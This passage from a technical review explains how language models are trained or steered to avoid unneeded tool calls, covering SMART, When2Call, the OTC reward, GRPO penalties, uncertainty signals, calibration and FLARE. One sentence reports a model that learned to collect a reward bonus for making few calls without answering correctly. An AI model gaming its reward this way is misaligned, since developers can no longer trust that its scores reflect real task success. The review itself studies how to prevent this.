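Many questions need a tool for only one part. Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2025), in *SMART*, therefore labelled the steps within a solution. They also gave a formal definition of overuse:

overuse rate = α × β

Here α is the share of all questions that the model can answer correctly without tools (not the price above), and β is the share of those questions on which it calls a tool at least once. If a model can answer 80 of 100 questions alone and calls a tool on 40 of those 80, its overuse rate is 0.8 × 0.5 = 40%. The rate can never exceed α, so a weak model can have a low rate just because it has few chances to overuse tools.

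The training data cover three areas:

- Mathematics: problems that mix easy steps with calculations that call for code.
- Time: questions that combine a stable fact, such as which company an executive is known for, with a changing one, such as that company's newest chip.
- User intention: vague requests, such as finding the next music festival "in my city", where the agent has to ask the user for details.

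GPT-4o split each question into steps, marked the steps that needed a tool and wrote a reason for each decision. People checked 5% of the data at each stage and accepted over 95% of that sample. Qian and colleagues then cut each solution at its tool calls, so that the model learns to write up to the next call and to continue once it has the result. This turned the 1,287 training questions about time into 2,574 records.

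The study based the labels for all five models, which ranged from 7 to 70 billion parameters, on GPT-4o's judgement. The models therefore learned general rules, such as searching for recent facts, rather than the limits of their own knowledge. These rules are more likely to suit a new model, but they can't reflect its particular strengths.

The table compares each trained model with the untrained model, which had the same tools and was prompted to use them only when necessary.

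| Model | Mathematics: calls per question | Mathematics: accuracy | Time: calls per question | Time: accuracy | Intention: calls per request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 3.90 → 0.60 | 13.3% → 22.8% | 1.67 → 1.00 | 49% → 64% | 3.80 → 3.60 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.93 → 0.88 | 51.0% → 54.8% | 2.05 → 1.05 | 56% → 67% | 3.77 → 3.80 |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 2.35 → 0.82 | 46.0% → 49.5% | 1.19 → 1.00 | 59% → 70% | 1.80 → 3.34 |
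| Mistral Small 24B | 1.55 → 0.79 | 76.0% → 69.8% | 1.73 → 1.00 | 62% → 66% | 2.52 → 3.89 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 3.53 → 0.94 | 67.5% → 72.5% | 2.08 → 1.01 | 63% → 66% | 2.71 → 3.51 |

Qian and colleagues report 24% fewer calls and 37% better performance, but these averages combine very different effects. Calls fell by an average of 65% in mathematics and 40% on questions about time, and rose by 33% on vague requests. The rise is an improvement, because each vague request lacked two to four details and the larger models had asked for too few of them. The 37% is an average of relative gains on five measures, three of which concern the user's intention. The other two gains were about 7% in mathematics and 16% on questions about time.

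Making fewer calls did not always reduce overuse. On mathematics, Llama 3.1 8B more than halved its calls, but its overuse rate fell only from 35.6% to 35.2%. The model had mostly stopped making repeated calls within a problem, but it still used code on about as many problems it could solve alone as before. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, the rate fell from 66.2% to 37.8%.

### When2Call: asking the user or admitting inability

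Calling and answering are not the only options. The user may have left out information that the tool requires, or no available tool may fit the request. Ross, Mahabaleshwarkar and Suhara (2025), in *When2Call*, built a benchmark and training data for these cases. They started from existing questions with a tool and a correct call, and had a language model write two variants of each. For a weather tool that requires a city and a date, the three versions might be:

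| Question | Correct response |
|---|---|
| What will the weather be in Oslo on Friday? | Call the tool |
| What will the weather be on Friday? | Ask which city |
| How many tourists will visit Oslo on Friday? | Admit that the tool can't answer this |

Every question in When2Call needs a tool, so a direct answer is always wrong. Unlike When2Tool, When2Call therefore doesn't test whether a model can recognise questions it could answer without a tool.

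Ross and colleagues at NVIDIA compared two ways of training on the data. In supervised training, the model learns to write the correct response. In preference training, each record contains a better and a worse response to the same request, and training makes the better one more likely relative to the worse one, usually with a penalty that keeps the model close to its earlier version.

A preference record for the second question might pair "Which city?" with a call containing a made-up city. Half of the records paired a correct call with a faulty one, such as one missing an argument or containing a wrong value, to protect the model's ability to write calls.

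The table shows how often NVIDIA's Mistral-NeMo-Minitron 8B chose the correct response.

| Correct response | Trained on other tool data only | With supervised When2Call data | With preference training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the tool (1,295 questions) | 97% | 88% | 77% |
| Ask the user (1,062) | 27% | 71% | 64% |
| Admit inability (1,295) | 17% | 40% | 66% |

Both methods greatly reduced unwarranted calls, but the model also missed more of the calls it should have made. After preference training, it missed 303 of 1,295, up from 34.

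Preference training looks better on a second benchmark, the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard. When a call was needed, the model wrote it correctly 62.2% of the time before training on When2Call, 57.5% after supervised training and 62.5% after preference training. When no tool fitted the request, it refrained from calling one 36.3%, 61.0% and 78.1% of the time, respectively.

The benchmarks may disagree because they test the model differently. The main When2Call test compares the probabilities the model assigns to four prepared responses and counts the most probable one as its choice. Ross and colleagues found that this can underrate models that have learned to phrase their refusals and questions in a particular way. The Berkeley benchmark instead scores calls that the model writes itself. The fall to 77% may therefore exaggerate how cautious the model had become, but a developer should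 check for missed calls before relying on such training.

The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the training method, because the datasets differed too. The preference data had 10,500 examples, compared with 6,000 for supervised training, and a call was the correct response in a larger share of them. It also included the pairs of correct and faulty calls.

Preference training could also teach a model when it needs a tool. Xu and colleagues rank four outcomes from best to worst: correct without a tool, correct with one, wrong without one, and wrong with one. A developer could make a preference record from any two of these outcomes, but Xu and colleagues used only supervised training. Other researchers use a similar ranking in reinforcement learning, with a reward that favours fewer calls.

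### New tools, lost abilities and retraining

When2Call gives some evidence that training can transfer to new tools, because Ross and colleagues took the training and test questions from different collections of tools. With either collection, the model can compare the request with the tool's description, which lists what the tool does and which arguments it requires. Transfer is harder for deciding whether a tool is needed, since that also depends on what the model already knows, which isn't in the description.

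The evidence on whether fine-tuning teaches models when they need a tool comes mostly from tests with new questions but familiar tools. After training with SMART, Mistral 7B's calls fell from 6.46 to 0.99 per question on MINTQA, a set of questions about new and obscure facts, and its accuracy rose from 10.3% to 25.8%. The search tool was the same one used in training. The main experiments by Xu and colleagues also used the same tool, and the same type of task, in training and testing. Neither result shows what a model would do with an unfamiliar tool, such as a company database that overlaps with its general knowledge. In a later test on When2Tool, plain fine-tuning did not reliably reduce calls.

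Fine-tuning can also damage abilities the developer wants to keep. As a comparison for SMART, Qian and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on ordinary worked solutions without tools, and its accuracy on mathematics fell from 53% to 41%. The solutions may have suited the model less well than its own way of reasoning. Ross and colleagues mixed general training data with their tool examples to preserve other skills, but supervised training on When2Call still made their 4-billion-parameter model too cautious about calling tools, and its score for correct calls fell from 57.9% to 51.7%. They saw the same excessive caution when they paired ordinary requests with random, irrelevant tools to teach the model not to call.

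Adding more examples may not solve these problems. Zeng, Ding and colleagues (2025) report in *iTool* that the gains from training on synthetic tool-use data shrink markedly as the amount of data grows.

The computing power needed for training varies widely. Ross and colleagues used eight servers with eight H100 GPUs each for three to four hours per model, about 190 to 260 GPU-hours. Qian and colleagues needed only four A40 GPUs, an older and cheaper type, because they used LoRA, a method that leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small set of additional ones. *EfficientTool*, by Mu, Pi and colleagues, also trains only a small part of the model. It is meant for small and medium-sized companies, which often lack both the hardware and good training examples.

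Labelling makes fine-tuning more expensive, because 10,000 training questions with ten attempts each require 100,000 answers before training starts. A developer who replaces the model has to repeat the labelling and training, and test again for lost abilities.

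## Reinforcement learning that penalises unneeded calls

Fine-tuning on examples requires the developer to decide beforehand which questions should get a tool call. In reinforcement learning, the developer instead writes a reward, which is a formula that scores each finished attempt at a task. Because the attempts come from the current model, the scores, unlike fixed labels, reflect what it has learned during training.

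Most of the studies below use a training method called GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) or a close relative. It repeats four steps:

1. The model attempts the same question several times, often 8 or 16, with its tools available. Randomness in its output makes the attempts differ.
2. The reward formula scores each attempt.
3. GRPO subtracts the group's average score from each attempt's score and usually divides the result by the group's standard deviation. The result is the attempt's advantage.
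4. GRPO adjusts the weights to make attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

### Four attempts at one question

Suppose a model attempts a question four times. The table shows each attempt's score under three rewards, all of which give 1 point for a right answer. The figures in brackets are the differences from the group's average.

| Attempt | No charge for calls | 0.1 off per call | 0.5 off per call |
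|---|---|---|---|
| Right, 1 call | 1 (+0.5) | 0.9 (+0.6) | 0.5 (+1.0) |
| Right, 5 calls | 1 (+0.5) | 0.5 (+0.2) | −1.5 (−1.0) |
| Wrong, 2 calls | 0 (−0.5) | −0.2 (−0.5) | −1.0 (−0.5) |
| Wrong, no calls | 0 (−0.5) | 0 (−0.3) | 0 (+0.5) |

Without a penalty, training reinforces the right answer that used five calls as strongly as the right answer that used one. With a penalty of 0.1 per call, training still reinforces both but favours the one with fewer calls. With a penalty of 0.5 per call, training discourages the right answer that used five calls and reinforces the wrong answer that used none, so the model learns to stop calling tools.

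As with Xu and colleagues' penalty, a call is worthwhile only if it improves the chance of a right answer by more than the penalty for making it. If a tool raises that chance from 30% to 90% but needs four calls, a penalty of 0.2 per call is too high, because the total penalty of 0.8 exceeds the gain of 0.6. Setting the penalty too high therefore discourages tool use first on tasks that need many calls.

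Several well-known systems do not penalise tool calls. Search-R1 (Jin and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to use a search engine and rewards only a correct final answer. ReTool (Feng and colleagues, 2025) does the same for a model that writes and runs code. ToolRL (Qian and colleagues, 2025) argues that the final answer is too coarse a signal and uses a more detailed reward, which gives credit for the tool and arguments the model chose. This teaches the model to write good calls but does not directly test whether it needed them.

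### OTC: multiplying instead of subtracting

Wang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Acting Less is Reasoning More! Teaching Model to Act Efficiently*, introduced a reward called OTC, for Optimal Tool Call. They first tried adding a bonus for few calls to the reward for a correct answer, but the model learned to collect the bonus by making fewer calls without answering correctly. OTC therefore multiplies the two:

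reward = r_tool × r_correct

Here r_correct is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a wrong answer earns nothing however few calls it took. Let m be the number of calls in the attempt and n the fewest calls with which the model has answered that question correctly so far. In the version for GRPO, the formula for r_tool simplifies to:

- If n is at least 1: r_tool = sin(πm / (m + n))
- If n is 0: r_tool = cos(πm / (2m + c))

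The constant c controls how quickly the reward falls, and Wang and colleagues set it to the maximum number of calls allowed. In the example above, n is 1, so the right answer with one call earns 1, the right answer with five calls earns 0.5, and both wrong answers earn 0.

When n is 0, a call can still increase the average reward. With c = 4, a single search multiplies the reward by cos(π/6), or 0.87. If the model is right 90% of the time with a search and 70% without, searching gives an average reward of 0.78, compared with 0.70 for answering directly. If the model were right 80% of the time without searching, answering directly would give the higher average.

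The table compares models trained with Search-R1's reward to models trained with OTC. It gives accuracy and, in brackets, searches per question. PPO is an older training method that doesn't compare attempts within a group, so the OTC reward for PPO always uses the second formula.

| Qwen2.5 model and method | Natural Questions: Search-R1 | Natural Questions: OTC | HotpotQA: Search-R1 | HotpotQA: OTC |
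|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, PPO | 40.3% (1.74) | 35.5% (1.01) | 27.9% (1.72) | 26.0% (1.03) |
| 3B, GRPO | 40.4% (1.43) | 44.4% (1.01) | 31.2% (1.80) | 36.5% (1.39) |
| 7B, PPO | 44.9% (3.28) | 44.6% (1.04) | 38.0% (3.74) | 38.3% (1.46) |
| 7B, GRPO | 39.9% (1.70) | 44.4% (0.99) | 34.1% (2.11) | 36.6% (1.01) |

Wang and colleagues report up to 68.3% fewer calls, from 3.28 to 1.04. But the 3B model trained with PPO lost 4.8 points of accuracy on Natural Questions. Its "tool productivity", their measure of correct answers per call, still rose by 51%. Because tool productivity can rise this much while accuracy falls, it is a poor guide to whether the model dropped the right calls.

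On Natural Questions, all four OTC models averaged about one search per question. A model that always searched exactly once would have the same average, so these results mostly show that OTC removes repeated searches. TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions that the models did not train on, provides better evidence of selective searching. The 7B model trained with OTC and GRPO averaged 0.43 searches per question with 59.7% accuracy, compared with 1.70 searches and 57.8% accuracy with Search-R1's reward.

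The search experiments also changed the prompt for OTC, telling the model to search if it lacked knowledge and to "make every search call count", so the results may not be due to the reward alone. Wang and colleagues left the prompt unchanged when they tested OTC on competition mathematics with a code tool. The 7B model's calls fell from 2.1 to 0.7 per problem on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), with accuracy unchanged at 36.7%. On the 2025 examination, calls fell from 2.1 to 0.8 per problem and accuracy fell from 26.7% to 23.3%, a difference of one problem in 30.

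*ToolSciVer* (2026) tested OTC's efficiency term with visual tools that help a model check scientific claims against figures. Adding the term cut calls from 1.05 to 0.74 per example, even though the test prompt encouraged tool use, and raised accuracy by 4.2 and 5.1 points on two benchmarks.

### Two explanations for overuse

Zeng, You and colleagues (2026), in *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, investigated why models call tools they don't need. They had 16 models attempt each problem in GSM8K, the set of school-level word problems, eight times without tools. They called a problem simple for a model if at least half of that model's attempts succeeded, and complex otherwise. They then let the models use a Python tool. The table gives average accuracy without and with the tool, and calls per problem in brackets.

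| Models | Simple problems | Complex problems |
|---|---|---|
| Six leading models, such as GPT-5.2 | 93.2% → 86.4% (0.53) | 16.4% → 46.0% (0.58) |
| Four trained by reinforcement learning to use tools | 93.2% → 89.9% (1.42) | 18.3% → 29.1% (1.57) |
| Six general open models | 95.8% → 81.3% (0.86) | 14.1% → 15.6% (0.93) |

The models called the tool almost as often on problems they could usually solve alone as on those they couldn't. The loss of accuracy on simple problems is harder to interpret because the same attempts apparently supplied both the labels and the scores without tools, so lucky attempts would make these problems look easier than they are. GPT-5.2 lost 4.3 points while averaging only 0.10 calls per simple problem, so calls alone could hardly have caused the loss. It resembles the effect Paturi and colleagues found from merely listing a tool.

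Some scores may also be wrong. This method classed 959 of the 1,319 problems as complex for Claude Haiku 4.5, but only 45 as complex for the much smaller Qwen3-8B. An error in the format or scoring of Claude's answers seems more likely than Claude being so much worse at these problems.

Zeng and colleagues also used a test from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard in which none of the available tools fits the request. Leading models made no call 80.2% of the time on average, compared with 62.5% for the open models.

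Their first explanation is that models misjudge what they know. They estimated each model's ability on each problem from 1,024 attempts without tools, and found that models did not consistently make fewer calls on problems they solved more often. Qwen3-8B averaged 2.2 calls on problems it solved without tools more than 90% of the time, and often made no call on problems it solved less than 20% of the time. The 2.2 figure is uncertain because the same model averaged 0.56 calls on simple GSM8K problems in the first experiment.

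To correct this, Zeng and colleagues used preference training on pairs of attempts at the same problem, where the better attempt reached the right answer with few calls and the worse one used many. Qwen3-8B then made 22.7% fewer calls, and its accuracy rose by about 1 point. A 32B model trained with ReTool made 82.8% fewer calls, and its accuracy rose by about 3 points. The effect on harder problems was uneven, with Qwen3-8B's accuracy falling from 43.3% to 33.3% on AIME 2024 but rising from 26.7% to 33.3% on AIME 2025.

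The second explanation is that rewarding only correct answers encourages calls, because even a tiny gain in accuracy justifies one. When Zeng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with ReTool's recipe, its calls on AIME problems rose from 2.2 to 6.8 during reinforcement learning. Some of the extra calls were probably useful, since training also made the model far more accurate. Zeng and colleagues argue that the calls exceeded a reasonable upper limit, but they estimated that limit from the model before reinforcement learning, when it could solve fewer problems.

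The stronger evidence comes from changing the reward. Zeng and colleagues took models already trained on correctness alone and trained them further, subtracting 0.05 points per call from the reward for a right answer. Calls were limited to 16, so the penalty could not exceed 0.8 and a right answer always scored at least 0.2, while a wrong one scored −1. On average over GSM8K and the two AIME sets, calls fell by 66.7% for the 7B model and 60.7% for the 32B model. Accuracy fell by 1.1 points for the 7B model and rose by 0.9 points for the 32B model.

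However, training without a penalty for tool calls does not always increase them. In *OpenThinkIMG* (2025), a model learning to use visual tools went from about 0.63 calls per example to between 0.10 and 0.12. The paper describes the pressure against unneeded calls as implicit in the training. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Agentic Reasoning* (2025) found that its strongest models reasoned longer and made fewer calls, of which over 70% succeeded. Whether calls increase probably depends on how much the tool helps with the training tasks.

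### When the model stops calling

Multiplying the reward by correctness does not fully prevent a model from stopping its tool calls. In *CARE-PO*, Ye, Yao and colleagues (2026) trained 4B, 9B and 27B Qwen3.5 models with their own version of OTC. After 300 training steps, the 27B model's average had fallen to 0.01 tool calls per attempt. In a longer run, it again stopped calling tools altogether, and its success rate in training also fell. The two smaller models did not collapse in this way.

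Part of the reason is how GRPO compares attempts. Suppose four attempts are all right, three with one call and one with two. With a penalty of 0.05 per call, the advantages are +0.58 for each one-call attempt and −1.73 for the two-call attempt. A penalty of 0.001 gives the same advantages, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which shrinks along with the penalty. Training therefore strongly discourages a right answer that used one extra call, however small the penalty.

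Once a model has nearly stopped calling tools, further training can't easily reverse this. If none of the attempts in a group includes a call, the group provides no evidence that a call would have worked better.

*AdaTIR* (Fang and Sun, 2026) addresses the first problem by calculating separate advantages for correctness and for calls. It caps the advantage for calls so that it can't outweigh the one for correctness, and applies it only to correct answers on questions that the model gets right in more than a fifth of its attempts. Calls on harder questions therefore aren't penalised.

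Ye and colleagues instead set a budget for each training task before training starts. A language model shortens a successful record of the task to its essential steps and lists the evidence that those steps had to find. The reward for a right answer is then

1 + 0.5 × tanh(γ(1 − u))

where u is the number of calls divided by the budget, plus the share of the listed evidence that the model didn't find. The constant γ controls how steeply the reward falls, and exact repeats of a call count twice.

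With γ = 1 and a budget of four calls, a right answer backed by all the evidence earns 1.23 after two calls, 1 after four and 0.62 after eight. A lucky guess without any calls earns 1, because none of the evidence was found, so guessing earns no more than doing the research within budget. A wrong answer can earn partial credit for evidence, but always less than a right one. Ye and colleagues also add the task's original successful record to every group, so that each has an attempt with calls for comparison, and none of their models collapsed.

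### Harder tasks, longer tasks and new tools

The next table breaks down the results by difficulty. Each cell gives accuracy and calls per problem, first for training on correctness alone and then for training with a penalty on tool calls.

| Study and model | GSM8K | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeng and colleagues, 7B | 92.3% (2.2) → 92.4% (0.3) | 40.0% (4.5) → 35.8% (2.3) | 23.3% (8.6) → 24.2% (2.5) |
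| Zeng and colleagues, 32B | 94.1% (0.5) → 94.9% (0.1) | 56.9% (3.2) → 59.2% (1.5) | 54.7% (4.1) → 53.3% (1.7) |
| Fang and Sun, 3B | 86.5% (1.19) → 87.1% (0.22) | 26.3% (2.52) → 29.2% (1.63) | 24.2% (2.58) → 23.8% (2.01) |
| Fang and Sun, 7B | 91.0% (0.83) → 92.8% (0.02) | 33.8% (2.02) → 37.1% (1.45) | 27.1% (2.01) → 27.3% (1.57) |

Calls fell by 80% to 98% on the school-level problems and by 22% to 71% on the competition problems, so the models kept more of their calls where they were more likely to need them. Accuracy was roughly stable, though with only 30 problems in each AIME set, changes of a few points could be chance. Fang and Sun also found that their model scored 4.8 points higher on AIME 2024 than the one trained on correctness alone when neither could use tools, which suggests that it had learned to do some of the work itself.

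For longer tasks, Ye and colleagues used 165 questions from the GAIA benchmark, which can require web searches, files and code, and set a limit of 20 calls. The table gives the success rate and calls per question. Users choose between CARE-PO's two effort levels with a line in the prompt. Training penalised each call more heavily at the low effort level.

| Qwen3.5 model | Before this training | OTC | CARE-PO, low effort | CARE-PO, high effort |
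|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 27.5% (8.27) | 28.1% (4.14) | 31.9% (5.01) | 31.9% (7.60) |
| 9B | 40.2% (8.26) | 40.6% (5.01) | 39.8% (3.42) | 43.8% (4.44) |
| 27B | 51.3% (10.66) | 52.1% (5.57), before its collapse | 57.4% (5.20) | 54.7% (6.12) |

OTC cut calls by 39% to 50% without lowering the success rate, so its savings extend to long tasks. By contrast, when Ye and colleagues only stated a call budget in the prompt, the 9B model made slightly more calls (8.50) and its success rate fell to 35.4%.

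Much of the saving came from ending attempts that were unlikely to succeed. For the 9B model at low effort, 58.5% of the saving came from attempts that would otherwise have reached the 20-call limit, and almost all of those attempts had failed anyway. A second model classified 21% of the removed calls as necessary.

Removing needed calls did more harm on shorter questions, most of which require combining two facts. After training with OTC, the 4B model lost 6 to 15 points of accuracy on all four sets of these questions. On HotpotQA, its accuracy fell from 45.2% to 30.6% as its calls fell from 2.89 to 0.77. With CARE-PO, the 4B and 27B models had no significant losses, but the 9B model lost accuracy on all four sets at both effort levels. Wang and colleagues had found little such loss with OTC, but they compared OTC-trained models with models trained on correctness alone, while Ye and colleagues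 compared them with the models before this training.

None of these studies tested models with tools that were absent from training. OTC's search models were trained and tested with a search engine, the mathematics models were trained and tested with code, and Ye and colleagues used the same four tools throughout. Their rewards also treat every first call the same, whatever the tool costs. A developer who adds an expensive database would have to include its price in the reward and retrain the model on tasks with answers that a program can check.

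## Estimating the model's uncertainty to decide on a call

A developer can account for a tool's price with a rule in the harness. For each request, the harness computes a score for how likely the model is to fail without the tool. If the score is above a threshold based on the price, the harness forces a call. Otherwise, the model answers directly. When the price changes, the developer only has to change the threshold and doesn't need to retrain the model.

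### Where to set the threshold

Let p be the probability that the model fails alone, c the cost of a call and g the value of turning a failure into a success. Assume for now that the tool always works. A call then gains g whenever the model would have failed and costs c every time, so its average gain is pg − c. This is positive when

p > c/g

Suppose a correct answer saves a shop 50 cents of an employee's time and a search costs 10 cents. The threshold for searching is then a 10/50, or 20%, chance that the model will fail. If that chance is 60%, a search gains 0.6 × 50 − 10 = 20 cents on average. If it is 10%, a search loses 5 cents on average.

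The rule depends on an accurate estimate of p. Suppose an overconfident score implies a 15% chance of failure on each of 100 questions, but the model fails 40. The harness lets the model answer all 100 directly, and the shop loses $20, whereas searching every time would have cost $10.

Real tools also fail. Let r be the share of the model's failures that the tool fixes, and h the share of its correct answers that the tool spoils. The average gain becomes prg − (1 − p)hg − c, and the harness should call when

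p > (c/g + h) / (r + h)

The table shows the threshold for the same shop with four different tools.

| Tool | r | h | Call if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always works | 1 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Fixes half of the failures | 0.5 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Fixes half of the failures, spoils a tenth of the correct answers | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.50 |
| Fixes a tenth of the failures | 0.1 | 0 | 2.00, so never |

### Four signals from the model's output

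The harness cannot observe p, so it has to estimate it from something the model produces.

The easiest signal to collect is the model's stated confidence. The developer prompts the model to follow its answer with a confidence score from 0 to 100. This takes one draft answer and a few extra tokens, and it works with any API. If the score is high enough, the harness returns the draft as the answer, so the run that produced the draft is wasted only when the harness calls the tool.

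Models tend to use only a few of the possible confidence scores. In *Self-DC*, Wang, Xue and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, gave a confidence of 0 on more than 65% of questions and above 90 on about 20%. Few scores fall in between, so moving the threshold from 50 to 60 would change few decisions about whether to call a tool.

A yes/no self-assessment estimates confidence without having the model draft an answer. The developer prompts the model with a question about whether it can answer accurately, and the harness reads the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" as the next token. If these are 0.6 and 0.2, the confidence is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75. This takes one short pass over the question, but the API has to return token probabilities. Because the model hasn't tried to answer the question, the estimate may not reflect a difficulty that would appear halfway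 through a calculation.

The harness can also use the probabilities of the tokens in a draft answer, which again takes one run. Suppose the model writes "The bakery opened in 1987", and the five words, treated as one token each, have probabilities of 0.99, 0.98, 0.97, 0.99 and 0.30. There are several ways to turn these into one score:

- The average, which Wang and colleagues use, is 0.85.
- The product, known as the maximum sequence probability, is 0.28.
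- The minimum, one of the measures in *Teaching Large Language Models to Express Knowledge Boundary from Their Own Signals* (2024), is 0.30.

The average token probability hides the model's uncertainty about the year, the only part of the sentence that matters. The product of the probabilities falls as an answer gets longer, even if every token is fairly likely. The minimum can be low just because another word would also have fit, such as "started" instead of "opened".

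To avoid the problem of wording, the harness can have the model answer the question several times, with some randomness, and measure how far the answers agree. If six of ten answers give 1987 and the other four give other years, the agreement is 60%. A related measure, semantic entropy, which *To Retrieve or Not to Retrieve?* (2025) credits to Kuhn and colleagues, groups answers by meaning before measuring how widely they are spread. Ten answers require ten runs of the model, and *DCR* (2024), which sorts multiple-choice questions by agreement, acknowledges that computing it is resource-intensive. Agreement also fails when the model repeats the same mistake, a problem Xu and colleagues encountered when they used agreement to label training questions.

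Several of these signals can be unreliable when a question is ambiguous. When asked where the Philadelphia Eagles play their home games, a model might name the city in half of its answers and the stadium in the other half. The answers differ even though both are correct, and a search would add nothing. According to the survey *Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models* (2024), many methods do not distinguish this kind of uncertainty from a lack of knowledge.

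### How well the signals work

Chen, de Melo and colleagues (2025), in *Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, compared how well several signals separate the GSM8K word problems that Qwen2.5 14B can solve from those it can't. They used AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen problem the model can solve gets a higher confidence than a randomly chosen one it can't, so guessing scores 50%.

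| Signal | AUROC | Seconds per problem |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum sequence probability | 68.5% | 25.1 |
| Internal Confidence (Chen and colleagues' method) | 66.8% | 0.3 |
| Perplexity, based on the average log-probability of the tokens | 65.5% | 9.8 |
| Model's probability that its own draft is true | 65.2% | 22.3 |
| Similarity in wording between repeated answers | 62.4% | 170.3 |
| Semantic entropy | 60.0% | 151.8 |
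| Yes/no self-assessment | 55.0% | Not reported |

Even the best signal ranks a pair of problems wrongly almost a third of the time. The signals based on repeated answers took the longest and did worse than those based on a single draft. The timings are only a rough guide, because perplexity and maximum sequence probability both need just one answer, yet one took 2.5 times as long as the other.

Internal Confidence, from Chen and colleagues, uses the same yes/no question but computes the probability of "Yes" from the activations at every layer and at the last several tokens of the input. It then takes a weighted average that favours the last layer and the last token. Like classifiers trained on hidden states, it requires access to the model's activations, but it needs no training. The ordinary yes/no self-assessment, which uses only the final output, did little better than guessing on these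 problems. It did better on trivia, scoring 67.8%, but Internal Confidence scored 71.9%.

Chen and colleagues write that Internal Confidence has the best AUROC in the comparison on GSM8K, but maximum sequence probability scores 1.7 points higher in their figures. They also acknowledge as a limitation that their method performs worse than methods that use a draft answer. Its main advantage is speed. A harness that has to decide before the model starts writing can wait 0.3 seconds for a check, but hardly 25.

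They also used Internal Confidence to decide when Phi-3 mini, a Microsoft model with 3.8 billion parameters, should receive search results for trivia questions. At some thresholds, the model used fewer searches without losing accuracy.

### Checking calibration

A high AUROC shows that a score puts questions in roughly the right order. The rule p > c/g also requires the score to be calibrated, meaning that the model is correct on 80% of the questions where its confidence is 0.8, on 60% of those where it is 0.6, and so on.

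To check this, a developer runs the model without tools on questions with known answers and groups the questions by the model's confidence. The table shows invented results for 400 questions.

| Confidence | Questions | Average confidence | Correct without the tool | Failure rate implied by the score | Actual failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 to 1 | 200 | 0.95 | 170 (85%) | 5% | 15% |
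| 0.8 to 0.9 | 100 | 0.85 | 60 (60%) | 15% | 40% |
| Below 0.8 | 100 | 0.50 | 30 (30%) | 50% | 70% |

The expected calibration error (ECE) summarises such a table. It is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the number of questions in each row:

(200 × 0.10 + 100 × 0.25 + 100 × 0.20) / 400 = 0.16

With the shop's threshold of 0.2, the uncorrected score triggers a search only for the bottom row. If the developer corrects the score by replacing each implied failure rate with the actual one, the harness searches for the bottom two rows. This correction needs no training, but the developer has to repeat it for each new model or kind of question.

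A low ECE does not make a score useful. If a model is right 65% of the time and always reports a confidence of 0.65, its ECE is zero, but the harness cannot use the score to distinguish between questions. On trivia with Qwen2.5 14B, Internal Confidence separated the questions better than a plain average over layers and tokens (71.9% against 67.0%), even though its ECE was worse (0.27 against 0.04). Poor calibration is easier to fix than poor ordering, because a table like the one above can correct the confidence values but can't improve the order in which they rank the questions.

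Shen, Zhu and Chen (2024), in *SMARTCAL*, applied this kind of correction to agents. They asked models to state at each step their confidence in the tool they had chosen, rather than whether they needed a tool. On one set of questions about little-known entities, more than 90% of the stated confidences fell in ranges where the model's accuracy was lower than its confidence.

SMARTCAL first runs the agent on held-out questions and records its accuracy at each level of confidence. A second model then uses this record to adjust the confidence the agent states on new questions. Before the agent starts on a question, GPT-4 Turbo judges whether the question is familiar enough to answer from memory and which tools would help. Across three models and three sets of questions, the full system reduced the average expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.264 to 0.207 and raised accuracy by an average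 of 8.6 points over two existing agent frameworks.

Better calibration did not cause the gain in accuracy. When Shen and colleagues used only the record of past accuracy, GPT-4's expected calibration error fell from 0.245 to 0.126, but its accuracy stayed at 57.6%. Accuracy was also unchanged for the other two models. SMARTCAL adjusts the confidence after the agent has used its tools. The corrected score could prevent unnecessary calls only if the harness used it before the agent made them.

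### Checking again during the answer

A single check at the start can miss gaps in the model's knowledge that appear later in a long answer. Two systems from retrieval research check for these gaps while the model writes. In retrieval, a model receives passages from a collection of documents.

FLARE, which Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Active Retrieval Augmented Generation*, works one sentence at a time:

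1. The model drafts the next sentence.
2. If every token has a probability of at least θ, the sentence stays.
3. Otherwise, the system turns the draft into a search query, and the model rewrites the sentence using the results.

The system never searches at θ = 0 and searches for almost every sentence at θ = 1. A wrong draft can also make a bad query. If the model writes that Joe Biden attended the University of Pennsylvania, searching for that sentence may return pages about the wrong university. FLARE therefore removes the unlikely words from the query or turns them into a question, such as "Which university did Joe Biden attend?"

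Jiang and colleagues tested FLARE with an OpenAI model from the GPT-3.5 series. On questions that require combining two facts, the model answered 51.0% correctly with FLARE, compared with 28.2% without retrieval and 39.4% with one search at the start. Much of this gain came from the choice of query rather than the timing of the searches. When the model searched for every sentence, it scored 39.0% with the previous sentence as the query and 48.8% with a draft of the next sentence.

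Timing mattered more on StrategyQA, a set of yes/no questions such as whether a pear would sink in water. The model scored 72.9% without retrieval, 68.6% with one search at the start and 77.3% with FLARE. FLARE's score fell once the threshold was high enough to trigger searches for more than half of the sentences. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to noise from unnecessary results. They found no significant gain on two other datasets, one of short dialogue replies and one of open-ended questions. Stopping to search and rewrite also requires extra model runs.

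DRAGIN, by Su, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *DRAGIN*, aims to ignore uncertainty that doesn't matter. For each token, it computes

score = H × a × s

H is the entropy of the model's prediction, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many possible tokens. The factor a is the largest attention weight that any later token gives to this one, and it measures how much the rest of the text depends on it. The factor s is 0 for common words such as "the", which therefore always score 0, and 1 for all others. If the model is evenly split between two years, H is ln 2, or 0.69, and with an attention weight of 0.4 the score is 0.28.

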